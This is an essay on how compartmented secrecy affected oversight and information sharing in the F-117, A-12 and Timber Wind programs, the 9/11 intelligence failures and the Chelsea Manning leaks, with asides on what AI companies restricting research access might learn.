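This protection was expensive. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, recalled in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994) that nobody could be alone with a blueprint. If one of two machinists went to the bathroom, the other had to lock the drawing away until the first returned. Rich's predecessor, Kelly Johnson, warned him that the security rules would raise his costs by a quarter. Johnson was making a prediction and disliked paperwork, so his figure is at best a rough guide to what Lockheed actually spent.

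The isolation also wore people out. Lockheed kept the design team small and tested the aircraft at Groom Lake, a closed base in Nevada. The Air Force then stationed its F-117s at Tonopah, another remote Nevada airfield, and let them fly only at night. It flew the pilots in on Mondays and back to their families on Fridays, so they had to switch between night and day schedules every week. Two pilots died in crashes, one in 1986 and one in 1987, and commanders suspected that fatigue had contributed. The government acknowledged the aircraft in 1988 partly so that its pilots could train in daylight.

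People sometimes cite the F-117 as proof that secret programs are more efficient. Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) examined that idea in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, a study for the research organization RAND. They credited two features that any program could adopt: the Air Force delegated much authority to the program office, and the contract set very few performance requirements. Both depended on trust between the government and Lockheed. Smith and colleagues thought the full set of circumstances was unlikely to recur, and that many of the controls waived for the F-117 existed because such trust was usually absent.

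Lockheed also took fewer technical risks than the aircraft's strange appearance suggests. It flew a demonstrator first and adapted engines from the Navy's F/A-18 and flight controls from the F-16, so it could concentrate on evading radar. Secrecy may have helped indirectly by keeping away officials who might have added requirements. But an open program could also use a small team, a short contract and adapted engines.

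### The A-12's fixed price

The Navy wanted its own carrier-based stealth aircraft, the A-12, to replace the aging A-6 Intruder. The A-12 was under special access controls from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). On January 13, 1988, the Navy awarded the development contract to a team of McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. The companies agreed to deliver eight test aircraft and make the first flight in June 1990.

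The contract set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The Navy and the companies would share any overrun up to the ceiling, and the companies would pay for everything above it. Such a contract can work well for a familiar kind of aircraft, but neither company had enough experience with the light composite materials that the A-12 required. The design ended up about 8,000 pounds overweight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). Both companies had access to the program, but they were also competing against each other to build an Air Force fighter. A Pentagon analyst told the magazine that they had technologies that could have helped the A-12 but seemed unwilling to share them.

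The first warning came in 1989, when a Navy cost analyst estimated that the contract could exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million. Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, the program manager, gave his superiors a lower figure because he expected the contractors to become more efficient. That October, staff of the Pentagon's comptroller drafted a budget paper projecting that the contract would exceed the ceiling by $500 million and run a year late. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the comptroller's office withdrew the draft after the secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, disagreed with it.

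### Who knew, and when

The Pentagon also had an independent office that specialized in finding such problems. Its analysts normally read the cost reports on large contracts and estimated each contract's final cost. But Wayne Abba, who worked there, recounts in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that they had no access to the A-12. The contractors wrote monthly cost reports, which the Navy sent every quarter to the secretary of defense's staff. The staff stored them under special access procedures, so the analysts who could have interpreted the reports could not read them, even though they worked in the same department.

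They got their chance because Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, had ordered a review of four major aircraft programs in December 1989. Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, wanted to know how each program was doing on cost, so he arranged access to the A-12 data on March 26, 1990. An analyst was read in that day and promptly told his boss, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. Christle also got access and compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at similar points in development. Within a day or two, he concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

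The Pentagon seems to have gained little by keeping these analysts out for the first two years of the contract. They were cleared government employees, they needed cost figures rather than radar secrets, and they found the problem almost immediately. An AI company that restricts a project to a short list of people could avoid this mistake by including an independent reviewer from the start.

Other access rules also hindered oversight. Navy headquarters normally received a standard performance report on each program, but the A-12 office did not send one because the software that produced it was on a computer in an uncleared building, according to Aviation Week (1990). In January 1990, a different group of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and had to leave their notes with the company for a security review. The company lost one set and then decided that the notes had contained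 nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the procedure seemed to follow the rules but objected to letting a contractor control the notes of the people overseeing it.

Secrecy does not explain what happened after March 26, however. Christle briefed Elberfeld on March 29, and Betti heard the estimate on April 4. Somebody mentioned the $1 billion figure to Cheney at a briefing on April 5, without much emphasis. Betti later told investigators that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. He relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the contractors. Christle was new to the A-12 only because the Pentagon had kept him out, so the access limits also made his warning easier to dismiss.

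On April 26 Cheney announced that he would continue the program and told Congress that it was going well. About a week later the contractors admitted to Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to tell Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, but his superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Calvert had Elberfeld cut his briefing to a two-page paper, then to one page, and finally told him not to bring it to the meeting. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors announced that the program would be late, that the overrun was too large for them to absorb, and that the aircraft would not meet some of the specifications.

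The secretary of the Navy assigned Chester Paul Beach, the service's principal deputy general counsel, to find out why the bad news had come so late. Beach's team questioned everyone under oath, from the contractors to senior Pentagon officials, and reported in November 1990. It concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the A-12's problems if people had used them properly. According to Abba, the contractors' cost systems were excellent and analysts had read the trends correctly, but no manager relied on their reports. Christle served on the team and drafted the recommendations on cost control, so the inquiry was not entirely independent of the dispute. But the inspector general's office separately interviewed many of the same Pentagon officials and considered Beach's account accurate.

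The Navy reassigned two officers and asked a third to retire early. Betti resigned in December, shortly after the inspector general criticized him for accepting general assurances without making the Navy or the contractors show where Christle was wrong.

The claim that access limits kept bad news from officials is partly true. The limits shut out the Pentagon's best cost analysts until March 1990, by which time trouble had been visible in the data for at least eight months. But the Navy's own analyst had access and had seen it coming, and in the last two months managers who already knew the bad news withheld it. Formal reporting to Congress did not solve the problem either. The Congressional Research Service (1989) noted that Congress had required regular acquisition reports on the aircraft despite its special access status. Such reports, however, depend heavily on the program's own figures.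 Abba acknowledges that ordinary weapons programs also run over budget and hide it.

By the end of 1990, nobody knew what it would cost to finish developing the A-12. The contractors estimated $5.4 billion and the Navy $7.5 billion, according to GAO, while the Pentagon's cost group suggested $10.6 billion, including the government's in-house costs. Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money to rescue the contractors, and the Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991.

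### The stealth knowledge that the contractors wanted

The companies had spent $3.88 billion by then and received $2.68 billion from the government. The Navy demanded about $1.35 billion back for work it had never accepted. The companies sued, arguing in part that the government had known how to solve many of their problems and had not told them.

Under the "superior knowledge" doctrine in American contract law, the government may not silently withhold vital information that a contractor would have trouble discovering. The Air Force had already flown the F-117 and was developing the B-2 stealth bomber. Robert Hodges (1996), the trial judge in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States*, recounted the A-12 contractors' argument that these programs had taught the government how to estimate a stealth aircraft's weight, manufacture its composite parts and design its engines and electronics. The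 contractors eventually got access to both programs but said it came too late, after they had spent heavily repeating work others had done.

Some evidence supported this. John Lehman, who had been secretary of the Navy when the program began, testified that everyone had assumed the Navy would have full access to B-2 technology. He thought using the Air Force's existing data would have saved an enormous amount of money in wind-tunnel tests and development. Lockheed and Northrop, the two companies that had led work on stealth aircraft, were also not on the team that won the A-12 competition. Northrop was on the losing team.

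The government replied that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had worked on other secret programs and might well have learned what they needed there. It also argued that it had no duty to share highly classified information, particularly when the contract listed what it had to share. The first argument could be correct, but proving it would have required evidence about programs that neither side could discuss in court.

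The case shows how hard it is to argue about a compartment without access to it. The government gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to B-2 and F-117 information, but the lawyers did not know about other related secrets and so could not tell which questions to avoid. In March 1993 they questioned a former Navy official, who revealed secrets the lawyers were not authorized to know. The transcript circulated as an unclassified document for about a month before security officials noticed. In July the same thing happened with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials had to seize copies of his testimony.

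Hodges stopped the parties from exploring the question further. He wrote that a trial with so many important facts missing would be a sham. He also distinguished blueprints, which officials can track and take back, from ideas, which they cannot. An AI company's algorithmic insights are ideas in this sense.

After 15 more years of litigation, the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous court that neither side could win. The companies had enough evidence to make their defense plausible, but a full trial of it would inevitably expose state secrets. It would be unfair to forbid the defense and still let the government collect on its claim. The companies therefore kept the $1.35 billion, and the government did not have to pay them anything more.

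The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the government has to share superior knowledge when that knowledge is highly classified. The lower courts had not ruled on the point, and nobody knew whether the parties could argue it safely. The Court sent the question back to the appeals court, which passed it to the trial court that July because answering it required findings of fact. The parties settled in 2014, before any court had answered it. The companies provided aircraft and services worth $400 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*.

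Nobody outside the compartments can therefore say how much it would have helped to get access to the F-117 and B-2 earlier. I suspect it would have saved time on materials and weight, but it could not have corrected an unrealistic price or schedule. Scalia reasoned that both sides must have accepted the risk that secrecy would keep some of their disputes out of court. He suggested that future contractors could allow for that risk when they negotiate the size and timing of their payments. A company building secret AI systems for the government would be wise to do the same.

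### Timber Wind

In 1987 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile defense office, began Timber Wind, a secret program to develop a rocket powered by a nuclear reactor. The reactor would heat hydrogen and force it out of a nozzle, which produces more push from each pound of propellant than burning chemical fuel does. The office hoped to use the rocket to launch interceptors quickly enough to destroy Soviet missiles. The program was unacknowledged until Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists helped expose it in 1991.

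The disclosure led to an audit, and in December 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the missile defense office had not adequately justified giving Timber Wind special access status. The finding did not mean that the work should have been public, and some of it may well have deserved ordinary classification.

The basic idea was already public, because the United States had openly tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s. Timber Wind's designers packed the reactor's fuel differently, and they may have had good reasons to protect the details. But a plan to fly a nuclear reactor was bound to be controversial, and critics suspected that the office wanted to avoid a public argument about safety. The audit's conclusion is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it, since officials can also overclassify a project out of habit or because they overestimate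 its importance.

The missile defense office ended its program in fiscal 1991, and the Air Force continued the work for a few more years. GAO (1992) reported that the Pentagon and NASA were pursuing separate approaches to nuclear rockets, with different fuel arrangements. Secrecy may have encouraged this split at first, but the split continued after Timber Wind became public, so the agencies probably had other reasons for it too.

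### What the programs had in common

In all three programs, special access meant that fewer outsiders could question the people in charge. The F-117's managers had a realistic design and a customer they trusted, and they did well with less supervision. The A-12's managers had an unrealistic contract and reasons to hide that. At Timber Wind, the people who wanted the extra secrecy apparently faced too little pressure to justify it. Special access seems to make a program depend more on the quality and honesty of its managers, which the committees that approve these programs cannot easily judge in advance.

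We cannot tell from three cases whether secrecy helps or hurts development on average. These programs are well known because one was a great success and two were embarrassments, while many ordinary special access programs remain hidden. The F-117 and the A-12 also differed in much more than their access lists. Lockheed flew a demonstrator before it built the full-size F-117 and did not have to share the work with a rival. A fair test would compare similar secret and open programs with similar contracts, but the Pentagon has not published the information this would require. The A-12 would probably have failed as an open program too, although Christle's office would have noticed sooner.

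## The 9/11 Commission and the cost of withheld information

Keeping analysts away from the A-12's cost reports wasted time and money. A decade later, American agencies failed to combine what they knew about two al Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who lived openly in California and then helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon on September 11, 2001. The Joint Inquiry Staff of the congressional intelligence committees disclosed in September 2002 that the agencies had known of both men before the attacks. Congress and President George W. Bush then created a bipartisan commission to investigate further. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, lists ten opportunities the agencies missed, eight of them involving Mihdhar or Hazmi.

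Strict secrecy rules explain fewer of the obstacles to sharing information before 9/11 than one might expect, given that the case is the standard argument against need-to-know. The obstacles also changed from month to month.

### Kuala Lumpur, January 2000

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem were planning to travel, and that Khalid and Nawaf would meet in Malaysia. The information came from sources with direct links to al Qaeda's 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. The officials following the case had only first names, but they suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot", according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Three 9/11 Hijackers*.

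The NSA could have learned Nawaf's surname by searching its own database, which held earlier intercepts from the same sources, some of them never distributed. The State Department could then have found that he had a U.S. visa. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and it waited for one. CIA headquarters searched its own files, found nothing, and did not ask the NSA to search, although no rule prevented it from doing so.

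Officials did better with Khalid. They tracked him from Yemen through the United Arab Emirates and got a photocopy of his Saudi passport, which gave his full name and showed that he too had a U.S. visa. On January 5, 2000, he reached Kuala Lumpur, where the local authorities watched him meet several other Arabs.

So the CIA knew that Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist, had a visa and could enter the United States. It should have nominated him for TIPOFF, the State Department's terrorist watchlist, and told the FBI about the visa, but it did neither. A CIA cable claimed that the FBI had received his travel documents, but the 9/11 Commission staff found that the weight of the evidence was against this. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, did hear about the operation that week and was promised that the CIA would tell the FBI if anything relevant to the bureau came up.

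An FBI agent posted to the CIA's bin Laden unit had drafted a message telling the FBI about the visa. A CIA desk officer told him to hold it, citing the unit's deputy chief, and it never went out. None of the people involved could later remember why. No compartment had kept the agent from reading the cables, but the information belonged to the CIA, and he needed its permission to send it to the FBI.

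On January 8 Mihdhar and two companions flew to Bangkok. The warning reached American officials there too late, and the men disappeared into the city. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors on January 12 that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, and on January 14 that officials were still tracking the men. The next day Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles.

### The cable of March 2000

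In early March, American officials in Bangkok reported that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on United Airlines on January 15. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable, but none acted on it. The desk officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur case had moved on to other work. There is no evidence that anyone told the FBI. Everyone at the CIA who needed to see the cable could see it, so restricted access did not cause this failure.

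The two men settled in San Diego under their real names, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone book. Mihdhar left for Yemen in June. In October, al Qaeda bombed the American destroyer USS *Cole* in a Yemeni port, killing 17 sailors. FBI investigators soon learned that a one-legged man called Khallad had helped direct the attack. The 9/11 Commission recounts that one agent recognized the name because a source who met with both the CIA and the FBI had already described Khallad.

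In January 2001 the CIA showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the source, who picked out Khallad. This connected Mihdhar to one of the planners of the *Cole* bombing. The FBI agent working with the source did not learn of the identification. He did not speak the source's languages, his CIA colleague usually did not translate for him, and he may have been out of the room copying documents at the time. He later received the reports the CIA distributed on these interviews, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which he did not have access to.

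This step resembles a compartment more closely than any other in the case. The CIA routinely kept operational reports to itself to protect its sources and methods. But this FBI agent already knew who the source was and how the CIA was using him, so withholding the report from the agent protected nothing. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, later testified that the FBI had had access to the identification from the beginning, but the documents show that it had not. An agency that cannot say who received a report will have trouble noticing when someone who needs it doesn't have it.

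### The wall

The FBI had its own barrier to sharing information, known as "the wall". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a special court approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents under easier conditions than an ordinary criminal warrant requires. Other courts read the act as requiring the surveillance to be primarily for foreign intelligence, because prosecutors could otherwise use it to avoid the stricter rules. The Justice Department concluded that prosecutors could learn what the surveillance found but could not direct it.

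The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* traces how people stretched this fairly narrow rule. In 1994 the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. Justice Department lawyers worried that a judge would find that investigators had misused their intelligence warrants, and that Ames might escape conviction. So in July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required sharing this kind of material with prosecutors but regulated how it was shared.

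The department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review then made itself the only gatekeeper, a role that Reno's procedures had not given it. It threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to the court if it could not control what information was shared. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe that they could not share any material from these warrants with colleagues on criminal cases, and eventually that they could not share any intelligence with those colleagues at all. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that officials were routinely ignoring the intent of the 1995 procedures.

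The NSA made this worse. In December 1999 Reno approved surveillance of three people abroad who had the legal protections of Americans, on condition that criminal investigators would need the Office's permission to see the results. Working out which NSA reports drew on this surveillance was complicated, so the agency put the restriction on all its reports about bin Laden. The reports on Mihdhar carried the restriction too, although they had nothing to do with the three people. An AI company could easily do the same by marking every document from a sensitive project as restricted because sorting them would take too long.

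### New York, June 2001

The agents investigating the *Cole* bombing worked in the FBI's New York office, mostly on the criminal side of the wall. On June 11, 2001, three analysts came to see them, identified in official accounts by pseudonyms: "Jane" from FBI headquarters, "Dave" from the CIA, and "Mary," an FBI analyst posted to the CIA's bin Laden unit. Jane showed the agents surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur and asked whether they recognized a particular suspect. The agents wanted to know why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were.

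Jane knew that one of the men was called Mihdhar. She had found NSA reports linking him to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, which the agents would have recognized from the embassy bombings. She did not share the reports because they carried the NSA's warning, and she had not asked for permission to share them. She apparently did not realize that one of the agents in the room worked on intelligence cases, which meant she could have told him everything.

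Dave also knew that Mihdhar had a U.S. visa and had planned to visit New York, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and that a source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he volunteered nothing. He later explained that a CIA analyst was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed that he would speak up if he knew the answers.

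Two days later Mihdhar received a new U.S. visa. He flew to New York on July 4, and nobody was looking for him.

### The late search

A CIA official posted to the FBI, "John", had reread the old cables in May. He saw the reports of Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's trip but did not mention them to his FBI counterpart, because he was thinking about an attack in Southeast Asia. He later asked Mary to go through the files in her free time. She began on July 24, and on August 21 she found the cable about Los Angeles and immediately understood what it meant. The next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in January 2000 and again on July 4, 2001. Both men went onto the watchlist on August 24.

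On August 28, Jane wrote to the New York office asking it to find Mihdhar. She marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. One of the *Cole* investigators read it and wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall prevented this and that he had to destroy his copy, and he replied angrily that "someday someone will die".

Jane had misread the rules. None of the information came from the special intelligence warrants, and the 1995 procedures did not cover sharing among FBI agents. The investigator could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the existing *Cole* case. The day before, the NSA had approved giving its information to the criminal agents. Jane thought an FBI lawyer had confirmed her view, but the lawyer denied it. Jane had not copied the lawyer on the email, so the lawyer never had a chance to correct it.

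The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles.

### Owners of information

No law seems to have prevented anyone in this case from passing on what they knew. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganizing the government, explains why people held back anyway. Officials risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little, and nobody bore the long-term consequences of classifying too much. The commission also thought agencies behaved as though they owned the information they had gathered, although taxpayers had paid for it. It wanted agencies to feel a duty to make the information available, and called this a "need-to-share" culture.

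The commission also objected that need-to-know requires someone to foresee who will need the information. Jane could hardly have shown that she needed the cable about Los Angeles, since she did not know it existed.

The argument about incentives is convincing for Dave's silence and the warning about careers, but it does not fit the March 2000 cable, which people at the CIA had already read. It also does not explain much of what went wrong inside the FBI, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) called "inadequately organized" to pass on enough information in time. According to the 9/11 Commission, FBI analysts often depended on personal relationships to see their own agency's files. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools.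 The managers he addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks, which was more a failure of the filing system than of their attitude.

Formal access limits probably did more damage in the military. An officer on the Joint Staff told the 9/11 Commission that papers about al Qaeda arrived there in a red ziplock package, and that many generals and admirals never had the clearances to look inside. The Commission counted this as part of the serious harm done by keeping counterterrorism policy within a small circle. Those generals and admirals would have had to develop military options, and the options that reached both President Clinton and President Bush were few and unimaginative.

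### Separating the content from the source

The 9/11 Commission proposed that an agency separate a report's content from its sources and methods when first writing it. The report would begin in the most shareable form that was still meaningful and go to as many people as possible. Anyone who needed more could ask for it. The network's rules would determine whether they got it, and each request would leave a record.

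Under such a system, everyone working on al Qaeda might have read in January 2001 that Khallad had been in Kuala Lumpur with Mihdhar. The CIA could still have kept secret who had identified him. Intelligence officers already wrote sanitized summaries, but the commission wanted them to write the shareable version first, without waiting for a request. At a White House briefing on the al Qaeda threat on July 5, 2001, an immigration official asked for a summary she could send to field offices but never received one.

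The method fails when the content itself gives away the source. If only four people attended a meeting, a report of what they discussed will cast suspicion on all of them, even if it doesn't name the source. Algorithmic insights in AI have a similar problem. A company can remove the code and experimental results from a summary, but a sentence saying that a certain approach works may be most of what a competitor wants to know.

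The commission's other main proposal was a decentralized network in which each agency would keep its own database but let staff at other agencies search it. The network would control access to particular pieces of data, not just to the network as a whole. Much of this came from a Markle Foundation task force. The commission thought that the technology already existed and that the harder part was writing the rules, which would need the president's backing. Without that backing, each agency would only modernize its own stovepipe, a channel that carries information up to its leaders but not across to other agencies.

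Jane's research gives the best evidence for this idea. Before the June meeting, she searched Intelink, a database of intelligence reports that several agencies used. She found the NSA's reports but nothing about the visa or Los Angeles, because the CIA had never distributed its reports on tracking Mihdhar. If she had been able to search the CIA's files, even a locked entry with his name would have shown her whom to ask.

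### The 2004 act and Directive 501

Congress had already lowered the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of surveillance, and a special appeals court confirmed in 2002 that the two could work together.

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which followed many of the commission's recommendations. It created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for giving intelligence agencies the greatest possible access to each other's information, consistent with national security. The director had to issue guidelines for removing details about sources so that agencies could distribute reports at the lowest possible classification. The act also required the president to set up an "information sharing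 environment" for terrorism, a decentralized system with access controls and audits. But it protected the existing legal authority of department heads. Most intelligence agencies belong to a department, so the director often had to persuade them rather than give orders.

The director's office did not turn the general principle into detailed rules until January 2009, in Intelligence Community Directive 501. The directive calls agencies "stewards" of information rather than owners. It also distinguishes discovering that information exists from getting to read it. Unless an agency obtains an exemption, it must let authorized staff elsewhere discover what it has collected and the analysis it has written. Those staff have a duty to search for and request the information their work requires.

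The most important change is that the directive presumes authorized people have a need-to-know when they request information they have discovered. A steward who refuses must give a reason from a limited list, such as danger to a source, and the requester can dispute the refusal all the way up to the director. Under these rules, Dave could not have withheld the information just by staying silent if Jane had run the right search. AI companies could adopt the same presumption for most of their internal research without opening everything to everyone.

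Agencies can still use exemptions to hide the existence of their most sensitive information, and some of these exemptions exist for good reasons. Wider access also gives each insider more to take. In 2010, for example, Chelsea Manning copied huge numbers of documents from a widely shared Secret network.

### Whether it would have stopped the attacks

Better information sharing might not have prevented September 11. The 9/11 Commission staff doubted that putting Mihdhar, Hazmi and Hazmi's younger brother Salem on a watchlist would have been enough. None of the three was a pilot, and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country. The watchlist also was not connected to the aviation authorities' no-fly list, which contained only 12 names. Mihdhar and Hazmi were added to the watchlist in August and still boarded a domestic flight on September 11.

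The FBI would have had a better chance if it had learned in early 2000 that the men were in California. Hani Hanjour, who later flew the plane into the Pentagon, joined Hazmi that December. In 2001 the two drove to Virginia and met a member of another hijacking team. Agents who patiently followed Hazmi could have uncovered much of the plot. But the staff admitted that officials might have considered such a long operation too risky, or thought the FBI wasn't capable of it.

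Even in late August, the FBI could have detained the two men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case if it had found them, and that alone might have disrupted the plan. Finding them in under three weeks would have taken luck as well as skill, although they were using their real names, driver's licenses and bank cards.

The 9/11 Commission warned against blaming everything on "information sharing". It thought such labels described "the symptoms, not the disease", and that the underlying problem was that nobody was in charge of the case. Nobody had the job of collecting what each agency knew, assigning tasks and checking that people did them. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told it that everyone involved had been responsible.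 The head of the al Qaeda unit said he had not thought it was his job to tell others what to do.

This is the stronger half of the commission's diagnosis, and the case of Zacarias Moussaoui supports it. The FBI arrested him in Minnesota in August 2001, after he aroused suspicion by paying to learn to fly a Boeing 747 with almost no experience. On August 23 Tenet received a briefing about him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The FBI's information had reached the head of the CIA, but Tenet regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until September 11. Cross-briefed people at an AI company could fail in the same way if they are allowed to see a problem but have no duty to act on it.

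The commission did find one period when government agencies worked well together, the weeks around the millennium. Arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border had put everyone on alert, and intelligence reached even local police departments and airport managers. The commission thought this sharing was at least as important as the general anxiety about the new year. But the CIA lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi in January 2000, just as the alert was ending. Officials on several continents had exchanged cables about the two men for days, but none of them was responsible for making sure someone was waiting for the men in Los Angeles.

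## Chelsea Manning and the widely shared Secret network

After September 11, agencies let people elsewhere in government search far more of their information. In late 2009 and early 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied several hundred thousand documents from shared databases she already had access to and sent most of them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secrets.

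### A classified internet

Manning used the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, which the Pentagon created in the mid-1990s. In their *Joint Statement for the Record*, senior Pentagon officials Takai and Ferguson (2011) described it as a classified internet. It connected about 2,000 military locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 Department of Defense users, all with at least a Secret clearance. Each organization chose what to post, and a search returned whatever the owner had left open. Some sites required passwords, but managing thousands of passwords takes a lot of work, and a large amount of data had little or no protection from people already on the network.

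An open file on SIPRNet, unlike a paper document, had no custodian to judge the reader's need-to-know, so a clearance and an account were often enough to read it.

The State Department's cables, which carry reports and instructions between Washington and its embassies, were on SIPRNet because of the push for wider sharing. The project began in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and became the Net-Centric Diplomacy database in 2006, according to trial testimony reported by Courthouse News. It was supposed to get diplomatic information to soldiers in the field. Patrick Kennedy, the under secretary of state for management, told the Senate's homeland security committee in March 2011 that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and paid for the work, in a hearing published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012).

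Senator Susan Collins asked Kennedy, of the State Department, why an analyst in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to her work. Kennedy answered that State could not decide which private or lieutenant in 65 agencies should see each cable, so it left that to the agencies. But Thomas Ferguson of the Pentagon told the same hearing that the owner of each SIPRNet site decides who gets in. Each department seems to have expected the other to check need-to-know, and neither did. State limited access fairly well within its own building, where the French desk and the Japan desk received different cables. An AI company that opens one team's research to another should settle in advance which team decides who can read it.

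The cables were on the network because of the reforms after 2001, but those reforms do not explain why they had so little protection. The 9/11 Commission had wanted shared databases with access rules and a record of each request. Collins pointed out that a 2007 law had also required military and intelligence agencies to install audit tools. The government set up the sharing first and left much of the protection for later.

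### From the SCIF to WikiLeaks

Manning joined the Army in 2007. Before she deployed, the Army raised her clearance and gave her access to compartmented information, according to the Army appeals court's 2018 opinion in *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw). In 2008 she signed two nondisclosure agreements and made a slide show warning colleagues not to post sensitive information online. She arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer, east of Baghdad, in October 2009. By all accounts she was an excellent analyst for her rank.

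Much of Manning's work involved "significant activity" reports, which soldiers file after events such as bombings and firefights. In a court statement reproduced by Law and Disorder, she said that these reports usually went up the chain of command within a day or two, and that thousands of people used the database that held them. She copied the reports from Iraq and Afghanistan onto a compact disc in the SCIF, carried the disc to her quarters and moved the files to a memory card. She uploaded them to WikiLeaks in early 2010, while on leave in Maryland.

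Back in Iraq she took more, including a video of a helicopter attack and about 700 assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. She also sent WikiLeaks an Army counterintelligence report about the site (*PE 045* in the court file), which called it a potential security threat. In late March she put Wget on her SIPRNet computer and used it to copy the cables. Wget is a free program that downloads files in bulk while the user does something else.

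Nobody paid attention to the discs because people routinely carried music and films in and out of the SCIF. Manning told Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had started chatting with online, that she would label a disc with something like "Lady Gaga", erase the songs and record the files in their place. Lamo reported her on May 25, 2010, and the Army jailed her a few days later. WikiLeaks had already posted one cable, about a dispute involving Iceland, soon after she sent it early that year. It published the Afghan reports in July and the Iraq reports in October, and began releasing cables in bulk in late November.

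The appeals court wrote that forensic evidence indicated Manning had downloaded about 250,000 cables. The charge sheet listed more than 380,000 records in the Iraq database and more than 90,000 in the Afghanistan database, although the judge later amended both theft charges to cover only "a portion of" each. The prosecution did not have to prove that Manning had passed on every document. According to *Transcript*, journalist Alexa O'Brien's record of the plea hearing, it relied on more than 20 reports from each war for the charges of transmitting defense information. Manning pleaded guilty to sending WikiLeaks more than 75 classified cables.

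### The missing controls

The simplest missing control was a limit on removable media. Many agencies in the United States had blocked open ports on their computers for a decade or more. In Iraq, intelligence staff had to move data quickly between American and allied networks, so commanders let them write discs. "We took a risk," Ferguson told the Senate committee. After the leak, the Pentagon disabled writing to removable media on about 88 percent of its SIPRNet machines. The rest could still write, but under strict controls, such as special terminals that require two people. Ferguson said units could still work as fast as before, and if he was right, the Army had gained very little by leaving the disc drives open.

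The second gap was the lack of an alert when someone downloaded files in bulk. The State Department's servers recorded the network address, date and time of each request, according to a department employee's statement, *PE 162A*, but nobody seems to have looked at those records until after the arrest. The Pentagon had begun to install monitoring software in 2008, and about 40 percent of the systems in the continental United States had it when Manning was copying files. No systems in the war zone had it, because the networks there were varied and each needed separate work. Collins complained that her credit card company could spot an odd purchase almost at once, while the military had missed a quarter of a million downloads.

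Need-to-know checks would probably have kept Manning, a brigade analyst in Iraq, away from the Guantánamo files and most of the cables. But her job was to study the Iraq reports, and she could have justified access to nearly all of them. Takai and Ferguson admitted that better controls could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Many AI researchers are in the same position because they look for patterns across other people's experiments.

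The appeals court's reasoning on the computer fraud charge shows how much the system allowed Manning to do. She argued that she had a right to open the cables. The judges upheld the conviction because she used Wget, an unauthorized download program, which bypassed the State Department's portal and went directly to the server. They wrote that clicking through the portal for each of the 75 cables "would present a different issue".

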